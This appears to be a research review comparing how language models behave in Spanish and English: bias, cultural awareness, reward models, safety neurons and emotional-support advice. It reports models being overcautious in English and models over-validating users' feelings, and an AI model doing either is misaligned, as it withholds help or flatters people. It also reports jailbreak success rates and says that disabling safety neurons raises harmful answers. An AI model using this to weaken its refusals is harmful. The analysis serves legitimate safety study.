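| GPT-4o mini | 93.8 | 97.0 | 91.3 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.5 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
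| DeepSeek R1 (7B version) | 98.0 | 95.8 | 74.4 | 80.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.9 | 83.3 | 70.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Uncensored | 71.1 | 52.3 | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 64.8 | 44.9 | 83.4 | 91.1 |

On ambiguous questions, four of the six models did worse in Spanish than in English, and their bias scores were higher. (The paper's text reports three, but its figures show four.) The drop was large only for the two Llama models. On clear questions, all six did better in Spanish. Robles and colleagues conclude that bias mitigation developed for English doesn't transfer effectively to Spanish. That conclusion fits the Llama results well but hardly fits those for GPT-4o mini and Gemini.

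For the four models that got worse on ambiguous questions, the two results may have the same cause. If a model is more likely to name someone in Spanish than in English, it will wrongly accuse people more often when the facts are missing and name the right person more often when the facts are there. The same model would be more cautious in English, sometimes too cautious. On this reading, the tendency to answer "unknown" doesn't fully carry over to Spanish.

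When Llama 3.1 Instruct answered an ambiguous question wrongly, the answer harmed the marginalized group about 64% of the time in Spanish and 66% in English. Its mistakes were no more prejudiced in Spanish, but it made many more of them. As a result, about 35% of all its answers to ambiguous questions harmed the marginalized group in Spanish, compared with 23% in English.

The other Llama model was modified to refuse less. It scored slightly better than Meta's original on ambiguous questions in both languages, so reducing refusals did not make it more prejudiced. Refusing harmful requests and avoiding stereotypes seem to be fairly separate skills, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

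All six models had worse bias scores on the full set of ambiguous Spanish prompts than on the translated ones. Robles and colleagues take this as a sign that culturally specific sayings are harder for models than translations. Most of the difference, however, seems to come from the questions about migrants. Gemini scored 0.037 on gender, 0.019 on race and 0.017 on class, all close to its 0.033 on the translated prompts, but 0.285 on national origin. GPT-4o mini went from no more than 0.069 on the first three to 0.514. (The captions of the paper's two tables by category appear to be swapped, and these are the figures that match its discussion of ambiguous questions.)

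This has two plausible explanations. Developers have used BBQ to test their own models, so the models may have learned to handle its themes in any language, but those themes don't include prejudice against Venezuelans in Colombia or Peru. Or the questions about migrants may be harder because the team built them from hostile social media posts instead of proverbs. Asking these questions in English would help to decide between the explanations, because a model that did equally badly in English would lack the right safeguard in both languages.

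The six models were small or inexpensive even by 2025 standards, and companies have since replaced most of them. The results are therefore better evidence of how safeguards can fail in Spanish than of how often they fail in current assistants.

### Refusing correctly and missing the culture

A second part of XL-SafetyBench comes closer to measuring cultural fit. Each country has 100 scenarios in which a user makes a harmless request and mentions, as a minor detail, something that would offend people there or break a local law. In one scenario for Türkiye, the user plans to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful, but asks for help with something else. The model passes if it points out the problem.

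The ten leading models noticed the relevant local rule or custom 69.5% of the time for the United States and 47.2% for Spain, and each model did better on the American scenarios. Across all countries, they were best on legal restrictions (56.3%) and worst on symbolic taboos such as unlucky numbers and unsuitable gifts (31.5%), perhaps because taboos, unlike laws, are often unwritten.

Some models did equally well on the Spanish scenarios despite very different safety records. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both identified 73% of the cultural problems, but attacks succeeded 45.8% of the time against Gemini and 4.2% against Claude Opus. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 both identified 57%, with attack success rates of 50.2% and 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest of the ten models to attack, missed 29% of the problems.

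To refuse to help with a fraud, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful, and post-training directly rewards it for doing so. In the cultural scenarios, the request is harmless and refusing it would be a mistake. To give a cultural warning, the model has to know the local norm, connect it to a passing detail, and raise it without being asked. Training on refusals gives it little practice at these steps.

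Models are often better at recognizing a norm on its own than at noticing it within a larger task. When Choi and colleagues gave the models a short message about the sensitive act alone, the models recognized the problem 83.2% of the time, compared with 49.9% when it was a detail in a larger task. Grok's rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%. The short messages also differ from the scenarios in length and framing, so hiding the detail may not explain the whole drop. But the lower figure is more realistic, because people usually bring an assistant a whole situation. A model might correctly explain the role of the family in Mexico if the imaginary woman in Guadalajara asked about it, and still advise her as though her brother's exam concerned only him.

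Choi and colleagues conclude that resistance to attacks and cultural awareness "do not always go together." That is well supported, but the two can still be related. Across all ten models, those that resisted attacks better also noticed more cultural problems, with a correlation of −0.74 between attack success and awareness. Much of this correlation comes from the three open-weight models. Among the other seven it was −0.27, which is not significant, though with so few models only a correlation stronger than about −0.75 would be. Developers that work hard on one may well work hard on the other, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

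The study's three models designed for Spain detected almost none of the cultural problems in the scenarios for Spain. ALIA-40B, from the Spanish Salamandra family, detected 2%, and RigoChat-7B and Iberian-7B detected none. Their size is probably part of the reason. Among the study's 27 models designed for particular countries or languages, larger models did better, and these three are far smaller than the leading ones.

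A safety score that counts only harmful answers makes a weak model look safe, because a model that doesn't understand a request can't help with it. Attacks succeeded against Iberian-7B 32.9% of the time, less often than against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in Spain. But 27.1% of its answers to the attacks were irrelevant or incoherent, and only 40% were proper refusals.

For Spain, the models noticed more cultural problems when prompted in Spanish than in English. Choi and colleagues compared English with the local language for seven countries. The local language did better by 0.9 to 6.3 points for Spain, France and Germany, while English did better by 1.3 to 4.2 points for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. The researchers suggest that much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing and academic research, is in English.

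Latin America could belong to either group. Mexico and Chile share a language with Spain, but foreigners have also written a great deal about them in English. In the emotion study, English prompts gave Mexican and Chilean personas higher scores, which would place them with Türkiye and Japan. Small differences in seven countries are weak evidence, however, and none of the ten countries in the benchmark is in Latin America. Choi and colleagues say that future work will compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

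## Where the differences arise in training and inside the model

A model's refusals and cultural fit can differ between Spanish and English. The cause may lie in the text the model learns from, in the scores that guide its preference tuning, or in how it represents each language internally. A poor command of Spanish is an unlikely explanation. Outsiders can measure only parts of this process, and much of how those parts connect is conjecture.

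### How much Spanish the models read

Few developers publish the share of each language in their training text, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the shares by having each open-weight model generate 100,000 texts and counting how many are in each language. This method assumes that a language's share of a model's output roughly matches its share of the training text, which researchers can check only for the few models with published figures.

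Some older models were trained on very little Spanish text. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) puts the Spanish share at 2.11% for Google's PaLM 2 and 0.11% for Meta's Llama 2. It also describes a test by Conde and colleagues in which a small Llama 2 model correctly defined 42 of 100 Spanish words and used only three correctly in context. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), 8% of Llama 3's training text was in languages other than English.

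*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes an open model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Multilingual text made up 4% of its training data. About half of that, or roughly 2% of all the data, was in Romance languages (Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian and Romanian). The developers report that this mixture maintained performance in Chinese and English, so the amount of Spanish in training data may depend partly on how it affects scores in other languages.

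At the other extreme, *MrBERT* (2026) reports a training set of 6.11 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), of which 0.52 trillion, or 8.6%, are Spanish. English makes up 67%, and German and French about 3% each. But MrBERT is an encoder, which turns text into numbers for other programs to use and doesn't write replies, so its training mixture is a poor guide to an assistant's.

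Spanish can become a smaller share of the training data even when the amount of Spanish stays the same. In a set of experimental mixtures, *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) kept Spanish at roughly 6.2 billion tokens while raising English from 20% to 60% of the total. The Spanish share fell from 5.6% to 2.8%.

For at least two of the six models in the emotion study, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B, the share of each language in the training data isn't public. Researchers therefore can't check whether the models trained on more Spanish fitted Latin American norms better.

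Even the exact share of Spanish text in the training data would not show what that text is about or which country it comes from. If outsiders writing in English spell out customs that Mexicans take for granted, the English text might state plainly that Mexicans are warm, while a model would have to infer this from scattered examples in Spanish. Much of what relatives tell each other about their feelings also never appears on public websites.

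This is conjecture, but researchers could test it on an open collection of web pages. They could count how often pages from Mexican and Chilean sites explicitly describe an emotional norm, and how often English pages about those countries do.

### What reward models know about culture

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can recognize a culturally appropriate answer. Its 8,576 questions in ten languages cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. Language models wrote the wrong answers using notes about a different culture.

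The test covers two types of reward model. Classifiers give each answer a single number, while generative reward models are language models that compare the answers in writing and pick the best one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the ten best models overall.

| Reward model | Type | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 77.5 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 75.9 | 69.2 |
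| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Classifier | 74.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 71.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Generative | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 70.2 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 69.5 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Generative | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Generative | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative | 66.8 | 72.5 |

All three classifiers scored six to eight points lower in Spanish than in English, while six of the seven generative models scored slightly higher. The classifiers' results fit the concern that judgments learned mainly from English don't fully carry over to Spanish. However, the right and wrong answers to the English idiom questions differed only subtly, which helped the classifiers and hurt the generative models. The English questions may therefore explain the contrast between the two types of model as much as the Spanish ones do.

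Averaged over these ten models, Spanish scored 70.9%, ahead of only Arabic among the ten languages. German scored 80.5%. This ranking is misleading because the Spanish, English and Arabic sets contain twice as many questions about values as the other sets, and those questions were the hardest. These three languages had the lowest averages.

The Spanish questions cover both Spain and Mexico, and the two aren't scored separately, so a reward model that did well on Spain and badly on Mexico could still get a middling result. The human checks were also fairly limited. Three students reviewed samples from every culture using machine translation, and they agreed only 72% of the time on whether the correct answers were appropriate.

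A reward model's cultural knowledge seems to affect the assistant trained with it. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models, one at a time, to train the same small language model on examples in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. The reward models' scores on the cultural test accounted for more than 60% of the variation in how well the trained models answered cultural questions, while their scores on a general multilingual test accounted for less than 10%. This evidence is direct but limited, because GPT-4o graded some of the answers and the culturally better reward models may have been better in other ways too.

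The researchers also altered answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures to test what the reward models responded to. Some edits changed the cultural content, such as replacing collectivism with individualism in a Chinese example. Others kept the content but removed the country's name, rephrased the answer or translated it. The best reward models reacted most to changes in content, while weaker ones reacted more to superficial ones. Two reward models, built on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, were biased toward English, which the researchers think is because the models' training text was mostly English.

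### Could preference tuning make a model too friendly?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspected that preference tuning led the six models in the emotion study to overrate friendly feelings, but did not test this.

Suppose two replies to the same message are equally accurate, but one has an extra friendly sentence and the reward model scores it 0.4 higher. The usual formula for preference tuning then gives about a 60% chance that a rater will prefer the friendlier reply (1/(1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 0.6). That advantage is small, but over many thousands of comparisons it could train the assistant to sound friendly in nearly every reply. If the habit persists when the model plays someone else, it will claim to show a good deal of friendliness even when playing an American who has just failed an exam.

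Zhang and colleagues give an example of a score that depends on tone. In an English-speaking workplace, someone politely declines to answer a personal question. A classifier preferred a reply that offered to discuss a shared project over two blunter refusals. The benchmark also treats that reply as correct, so the example shows that a slightly friendlier reply can score higher, but not that reward models give friendliness too much weight.

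The emotion study's results fit the hypothesis in one respect. The models overrated friendliness relative to pride, but most still rated anger above guilt. A general preference for engaging emotions would have raised their ratings of guilt and shame too, whereas a tendency to be pleasant would mainly affect ratings of positive emotions.

If the habit is stronger in English, it could also help explain why the models used the rating scale differently in the two languages, and therefore part of the advantage of English prompts.

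All six models had already gone through post-training, so a better test would be to give the questionnaire in both languages to versions of an open model saved before and after preference tuning. If the excess friendliness appeared only after tuning and was larger in English, the hypothesis would look much stronger. If it was there before tuning, the training text would be the more likely source.

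### Comparing the assistant in 31 languages

Researchers can also look inside an open model, where each layer represents every token of a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Just as two numbers give a point on a map, this longer list gives a point in a space with more dimensions, called activation space. Researchers find the direction that corresponds to a behavior by taking the average activations when the behavior is present and subtracting the average when it is absent.

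Take an invented model with only two activations. In English, they average (5, 6) when it answers as an assistant and (2, 2) when it plays a role, so the assistant direction is (3, 4). In Spanish, the averages are (6, 4) and (2, 1), which gives (4, 3). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions a and b agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|) = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

A result of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. Length doesn't matter, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity near 0, so even a fairly low figure can indicate a real resemblance.

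Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, had Qwen3-32B answer 50 questions in 31 languages, first as itself and then in 30 roles, including an elder, a musician and an alien. One question was how to respond to someone who feels like a failure next to their successful siblings. The researchers used a second model to select the answers in which Qwen fully played its role, then subtracted the average activations for those answers from the average for ordinary answers.

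Of the 30 languages other than English, Spanish had the direction most similar to the English one, at 0.911. Swahili had the least similar, at 0.378, and the average was 0.743. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, so the Spanish direction differs from the English one only slightly more than the two English runs differ from each other (about 24 degrees compared with 14). Some of the extra difference could be chance, because the researchers report repeat runs for English and Swahili but not for Spanish.

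Yoo and colleagues checked which words each direction makes the model more likely to produce. The first word their method selected was "recommendations" for both Spanish and English, so the two directions also seem similar in content.

Languages with a larger share of web pages generally came closer to English, even after the researchers accounted for how much each language's vocabulary resembles English. But Chinese, which has plenty of text, scored only 0.621. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that Chinese post-training may have added some rule-following to the assistant. If so, a language's role in post-training can matter as much as the amount of text on the web.

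The small difference for Spanish could still matter in practice. Lu and colleagues, who first identified the assistant direction in English, proposed a safeguard that adjusts a model's activations when they drift too far toward role-play. When Yoo and colleagues applied the limit set for English, the average ordinary answer stayed within it in English but fell outside it in all 30 other languages, including Spanish. The safeguard would therefore tend to alter ordinary Spanish replies but not similar English ones.

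A similarity of 0.911 doesn't mean that 91% of the English tuning carries over. The subtraction removes anything that Spanish changes equally in ordinary and role-played answers. In the invented model, for example, adding 1 to the second number in both Spanish averages would leave the direction at (4, 3). If Qwen were cooler in Spanish in both kinds of answer, this comparison could miss it.

Qwen 3 32B was also one of the six models in the emotion study, where English prompts improved its score for the Latin American personas. Its portrayal of a Mexican can therefore change with the prompt language even when its assistant direction stays much the same. This can happen because the questionnaire asked Qwen to play a role, while the assistant direction describes how Qwen answering as itself differs from the roles it plays.

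### Why refusals can carry over

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) switched off individual units, called neurons, in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted to find the neurons that matter when a model refuses a harmful request but not when it answers an ordinary one. Some of these safety neurons were the same in English and another language.

The shared safety neurons made up less than 0.3% of the total. Switching them off in Qwen raised the share of harmful answers in languages other than English from 18% to 28% on one set of prompts, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Languages that shared more safety neurons with English also tended to have fewer harmful answers.

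The researchers then trained only the English safety neurons, using harmful requests paired with refusals in several languages. When they left Bengali out, Llama's rate of harmful answers in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one set of prompts and from 73% to 15% on another. So safety training can improve refusals in a language it doesn't include.

Training on English examples alone was much less reliable. Averaged over the test languages, it cut harmful answers from 30% to 7% in Llama but raised them from 8% to 43% in Google's Gemma 2. A developer who tunes a model in English can't assume that its refusals will improve in every language.

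Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for pathways, meaning connections between safety neurons in neighboring layers. They compared English with nine other languages, including Italian, a close relative of Spanish. Disrupting the pathways shared with English raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 33% to 92%, while disrupting random ones had almost no effect. Disrupting all the safety pathways, including the shared ones, unexpectedly raised the rate less, to 83%. The shared pathways therefore matter, but these results don't establish what proportion of the model's safety depends on them.

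Miao and colleagues also found that safety training reduced harmful answers in languages it didn't include. In Gemma 2, the average rate in those languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on the harder set of prompts. The two studies' findings agree, but the studies share two authors and use similar methods, so neither independently confirms the other.

### What follows for Spanish

Neither safety study lists Spanish among its languages. Spanish is a good candidate for this kind of transfer because it is close to English in Qwen3-32B, but good refusals in Spanish don't have to come from English. For example, *Do You Know About My Nation?* reports that Meta safety-tuned Llama 3 for eight languages, including Spanish. Closeness to English in one model also doesn't guarantee good refusals in another, as Grok's much weaker safeguards in Spanish show.

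A close match with English could even be a disadvantage for cultural fit. *Who Transfers Safety?* warns that using English as the anchor risks imposing "anglocentric safety norms" on other cultures. The risk is probably greater for manners than for refusals. If manners carry over from English in the same way, a Mexican user may get advice in fluent Spanish that follows American norms.

Results from Qwen3-32B alone can't show how common this is. Yoo and colleagues found the same general trend in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, but it was much weaker in Llama. The correlation between a language's share of web pages and its similarity to English was 0.83 in Gemma and 0.48 in Llama. Outsiders can't run the same test on ChatGPT or Claude because the companies don't release their internal numbers. The researchers also used a single Spanish translation that no native speaker had checked, so the result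 isn't evidence about Mexican or Chilean Spanish in particular.

The study can't establish what causes the pattern either. To find the cause, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of Spanish, varying the training text and the post-training examples separately. An easier step would be to find the direction in a model's activations that separates warm replies from cool ones, then compare it between English prompts and Spanish prompts written in Mexico, Chile and Spain.

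## Emotional support and personal advice in Spanish

A difference in warmth between an assistant's Spanish and English replies would matter most to people who bring it their personal problems, and many people do. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries through an online panel in November 2025. In Spain, 49% said they had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 59% in the United Kingdom and about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Across the seven countries, users most often sought help with stress or anxiety (49%), and 30% sought help with a relationship.

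The researchers chose countries that supply large shares of ChatGPT's visitors. Spain was the only Spanish-speaking one, so the survey has no figure for any Latin American country. Spain's figure would be a poor substitute, since use differed so much even between Spain and France.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that British and American users trusted chatbots more and saw more benefit in them than users in continental Europe did, even after accounting for age, religion and social status. The difference could reflect attitudes to technology or mental health, or assistants may give better support in English. Their survey asked users for their opinions and did not assess the replies they received.

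Some people switch to English when they use AI. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries. Of those whose main language wasn't English, 89.5% (about 60 people) said they switched languages, usually to English and mainly because they thought the answers were better. Half of the respondents worked in technology or engineering, where they mostly used AI for coding, and Cohere recruited through social media and research contacts. It gives no separate figures for Spanish speakers. The survey is therefore weak evidence that someone in Guadalajara would switch to English to discuss a family problem, and many people there don't speak enough English to do so.

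### Advice in Spanish and advice from a "native speaker"

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, an August 2026 study by Jinhee Won and Xinlan Emily Hu, shows how advice changes when people use their own language. It uses 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, divided equally among work, friends, relationships and family. One person asked how to stop a father-in-law from entering the house unannounced. The researchers translated the questions into Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, German, Dutch, Swedish, Turkish, Arabic, Persian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

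They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. In the main comparison, each model answered every question in these ways:

- in English, with no persona
- in the other language, after which it translated its answer into English for scoring
- in English, after the instruction "You are a native Spanish speaker" (or Korean, and so on)

GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for directness, formality, emotional expressiveness, concreteness and social attunement (attention to people's feelings and relationships). It also rated eight kinds of practical guidance, such as planning, problem-solving and thinking through consequences. A word-counting program measured features such as positive tone.

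In a separate task, the models had to choose the best course of action. Confrontation meant raising the issue directly with the person or with someone in authority. Disengagement meant pulling back or waiting, and redirection meant a less direct approach, such as mediation or compromise.

The table combines the results for Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. The first four rows show the difference from ordinary English answers in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

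| Measure | English | Answer in the user's language | English answer as a native speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 0 | −0.51 | −1.08 |
| Social attunement | 0 | −0.31 | −0.66 |
| Emotional expressiveness | 0 | −0.20 | −0.51 |
| Positive tone | 0 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Chose confrontation | 34.1% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| Chose redirection | 52.0% | 56.7% | 50.8% |
| Chose disengagement | 13.9% | 12.7% | 15.8% |

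Answers in the three Romance languages gave less practical guidance and focused less on relationships than the English answers did. Poor translation of the questions probably didn't cause this. When the researchers translated the questions back into English and had the models answer those versions, the guidance score was the same as for the originals.

When the models read the question in the Romance language but answered in English, guidance fell by 0.25, about half of the total loss. The rest could come from writing in the Romance language, or from translating the answer into English, which may remove some detail.

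The study reports only a few figures for Spanish alone. After translation, the Spanish questions stayed closest to the originals among the twelve languages, with an average similarity of 0.976 out of 1. Answers written in Spanish were about as direct as English answers from a "native Spanish speaker" persona, differing by only 0.02 standard deviations. But the persona answers gave less of all eight kinds of practical guidance.

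The effect of language also depended on the model. Models gave less guidance in the twelve other languages than in English, and the average drop ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.79 for a mid-sized Gemma 4. Although Claude had the smallest drop, it recommended confrontation about half as often in the other languages (19.3% of the questions) as when it answered the versions translated back into English (38.4%).

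Less confrontation might suit people who value *simpatía*, the Latin American preference for warm and pleasant interactions. But the models moved away from confrontation even more in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so this doesn't look like an adaptation specific to Latin America. No Spanish speakers judged the advice, either.

### Why a persona can't stand in for a Spanish-speaking user

Won and Hu's results show that prompting a model in English and telling it to be Mexican is a risky way to study the advice Mexicans receive. The Romance-language personas lost about twice as much practical guidance as answers written in those languages, while their tone became more positive. Answering in a Romance language also moved the models' recommendations from confrontation towards redirection, but the personas' recommendations did not differ significantly from those in ordinary English.

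In one of the study's examples, someone complained that her boyfriend always responds to criticism by saying he didn't mean it. When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that the criticism was meant to help the relationship and wasn't an attack. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

The persona also describes the adviser, not the person asking for advice. Won and Hu suggest that a persona encourages a model to adopt a recognizable social attitude, while writing in the language preserves more of the step-by-step advice.

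Won and Hu tried two other wordings of the persona on 100 of the questions, including one that said the person grew up using the language, and guidance still fell. They never named a country, so a Mexican persona might produce different advice, but a researcher would still have to compare that advice with replies to Mexicans writing in Spanish before using the persona as a substitute.

### Comparing empathy in two replies

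Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, measured whether a model shows the same kinds of empathy in different languages. They took 100 messages from people seeking support on Reddit, translated them from English into 30 languages, including Spanish, and had twelve models reply. They then translated the replies into English, and three trained classifiers checked each one for a particular element of empathy:

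- emotional reaction, such as expressing warmth or compassion
- interpretation, which acknowledges what the person is going through
- exploration, which shows an interest in finding out more about the person's feelings

Each reply r gets a profile e(r) of three digits, with 1 for an element that is present and 0 for one that is absent. For n messages, the consistency between English and Spanish is

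C = (1/n) Σ 1[e(r_English) = e(r_Spanish)]

The expression inside the sum equals 1 if the profiles are identical and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the imaginary woman in Guadalajara writes about her brother in both languages. The English reply expresses sympathy for what her family is going through, acknowledges that her brother's remark has frightened her, and includes a question about how she is coping, so its profile is (1, 1, 1). The Spanish reply expresses equal sympathy and acknowledges her fear, but follows this with advice rather than a question, so its profile is (1, 1, 0). The pair scores 0, the same as if the Spanish reply had shown no empathy.

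If the Spanish reply had also asked how she was coping, the pair would score 1, whether or not either reply suited a Mexican family.

The paper reports its scores by language family and groups Spanish with French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, German and Dutch. In this group, GPT-4o gave matching profiles for 88% of the messages, GPT-4o mini for 83%, Qwen 2.5 72B for 72%, Gemini 2.0 Flash for 62% and Llama 3.1 8B for 55%. These models are old now, but the range shows that a user's choice of assistant could matter a good deal.

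Some of the mismatches are probably measurement errors. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time for emotional reaction, 87% for interpretation and 96% for exploration. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all three right for about 73% of replies. Native speakers confirmed that the Spanish translations preserved factual information well, but nobody checked whether they preserved the empathy.

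Matching the English reply is also a fairly low standard. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed English replies to 101 Reddit posts. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 each restated the person's problem in at least 97% of their replies and gave advice in at least 89%, but asked a question in at most 11%. Raters still found these replies more empathic than ones written by people. A model that replied the same way in Spanish could score well for consistency without ever asking the woman what worried her most.

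### Support that takes account of culture

For *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (2026), Liu, Arnaout and colleagues built CultureCare, a collection of 462 Reddit posts from people in distress. The posts concern Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish culture. People from each culture marked the passages that expressed distress and those that reflected cultural values, norms or knowledge.

In one post, a 17-year-old from Sudan wrote that he used boxing to manage his anger because stigma kept him from going to therapy. An ordinary model reply praised him for finding something that helped. A culturally adapted reply acknowledged that Arab men are expected to be stoic and suggested talking to a trusted relative or friend.

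The researchers compared several sets of instructions for three small open models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average scores for cultural awareness.

| Instructions | Aya Expanse 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as a Reddit user | 3.37 | 3.24 | 3.12 |
| Play someone from the poster's culture | 3.51 | 3.61 | 3.26 |
| Follow guidelines for cross-cultural counseling | 3.69 | 3.49 | 3.30 |
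| Use the cultural details marked in the post | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Combine the culture, guidelines and details | 4.16 | 3.77 | 3.53 |

The paper concludes that role-play works less well than guidelines or marked details. That holds for Aya and Qwen, but Llama's replies scored higher for cultural awareness with role-play than with guidelines or marked details alone. However, role-play did not make any of the three models more emotionally supportive, which is another reason to doubt that a persona can substitute for good advice.

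Two people from each culture also chose the best replies to 30 posts for each model. The version they found most culturally aware always used the marked details, alone or with the other instructions. This is encouraging, but people had found and marked those details. An ordinary assistant would have to identify them itself, and Choi and colleagues showed that models often miss cultural details in a longer request.

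Two psychologists assessed 200 replies for safety and usefulness in training therapists. They agreed that the models' replies avoided adding to the person's distress 80% of the time, compared with 28% for replies from Reddit users. Anonymous commenters are an easy standard to beat, so the result doesn't show that the models would compare well with a friend or counselor.

CultureCare includes no Latin American culture, and its results varied too much across cultures to assume that the same instructions would help in Latin America. The combined instructions raised Llama's cultural score from 2.98 to 3.93 for the Arabic posts, but slightly lowered it for the German ones, from 2.67 to 2.58.

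### Warnings from Ukrainian and Japanese

Much of this research relies on AI judges, and a comparison of English and Ukrainian gives reason to be wary of them. *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) tested three models on 500 messages about problems such as panic, loneliness and displacement. A native Ukrainian speaker rated a sample of 300 replies on a scale of 1 to 5. Empathy scores were lower in Ukrainian than in English for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.72 versus 3.44) and Llama 3.3 (2.58 versus 3.70), but higher for DeepSeek-V3 (3.56 versus 3.14).

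Three AI judges largely missed the declines. On cultural fit, the human rater gave Gemini 3.70 in English and 2.50 in Ukrainian, but the AI judges' average rose from 2.60 to 3.32. There was only one human rater, so some of this disagreement may be personal taste. Spanish also has far more training text than Ukrainian, so a similar fall in quality seems less likely in Spanish. Still, Won and Hu relied on AI judges for their ratings of style and guidance. A second AI judge mostly agreed with the first, but this doesn't show that Spanish speakers would agree.

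Models can also offer too much sympathy. In *I Understand How You Feel*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether the next reply in an English or Japanese conversation should validate the user's emotions, which means telling them that their feelings make sense. A little over a third of the cases called for validation, according to labels assigned mostly by a classifier. The results imply that Llama 3.1 8B would have validated the user in about 86% of the English cases and 96% of the Japanese ones.

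A small GPT-4.1 model also did so too often, and more in Japanese than in English. Neither study shows whether Spanish replies are too cold or too eager to agree. A Spanish test would need to check for both, because a warmer reply isn't always more supportive.

### Crisis replies and Latin American users

There is very little direct evidence on crisis replies in Spanish. In Baluta's test, Claude's Spanish reply to a message about emotional support centered on *acompañamiento*, the idea of staying beside someone through a difficult time, which Baluta describes as a Latin American concept. This seems to fit the region's expressive interdependence well, in which people show warmth to maintain relationships. But the Spanish reply did not include a helpline, and among the languages tested, only the German reply did.

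*Between Help and Harm* (2025) sets out criteria for an exemplary response to suicidal thoughts. The model should be compassionate, check for immediate danger, offer resources suited to the person's age and location, and encourage contact with professionals or trusted people. Choosing a helpline is harder in Spanish than in German, because most people who write in German can use a German helpline, while no single number works across some twenty Spanish-speaking countries. An assistant that doesn't know the user's country should probably ask, and also give advice that applies anywhere.

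The number may also have been missing by chance. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that a model nearly always expressed empathy and suggested seeking help in general terms, but offered specific resources inconsistently. The study did not test Spanish. To learn whether Spanish makes this worse, researchers would have to send the same message many times in both languages, stating the country each time.

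Developers are already building support tools for Spanish speakers. *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026) describes a Telegram chatbot by Mármol-Romero and colleagues that encourages adolescents aged 12 to 18 to express their emotions. The paper also warns that many such projects lack human checks on their replies.

Local conditions also affect whether advice is usable. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters et al., 2025) describes workshops in Latin America whose themes included crime, access to medication, and relatives' emotional and financial dependence on each other. Telling the woman in Guadalajara to find her brother a therapist helps only if the family can reach one and pay for the visits.

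There appears to be no study in which Latin Americans compared an assistant's replies to the same personal problem in Spanish and English. The closest experiment, reported in *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails* (2025), concerned political and moral disagreements. Participants from the United States and Latin America discussed issues such as abortion and the death penalty with a Llama chatbot in their native languages. One version of the chatbot presented the range of views within a particular country, such as the United States, Mexico or Colombia. Another was stubborn and offered no cultural background.

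The version with cultural background increased empathy for people from other cultures among the American participants, but not among the Latin Americans. The chatbot may have been less effective in Spanish or Portuguese, or less accurate about Latin American opinion, or the participants may have started with different attitudes. The experiment measured how users felt about other people, not whether they felt understood themselves.

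## Which Spanish the models speak and whose culture they know

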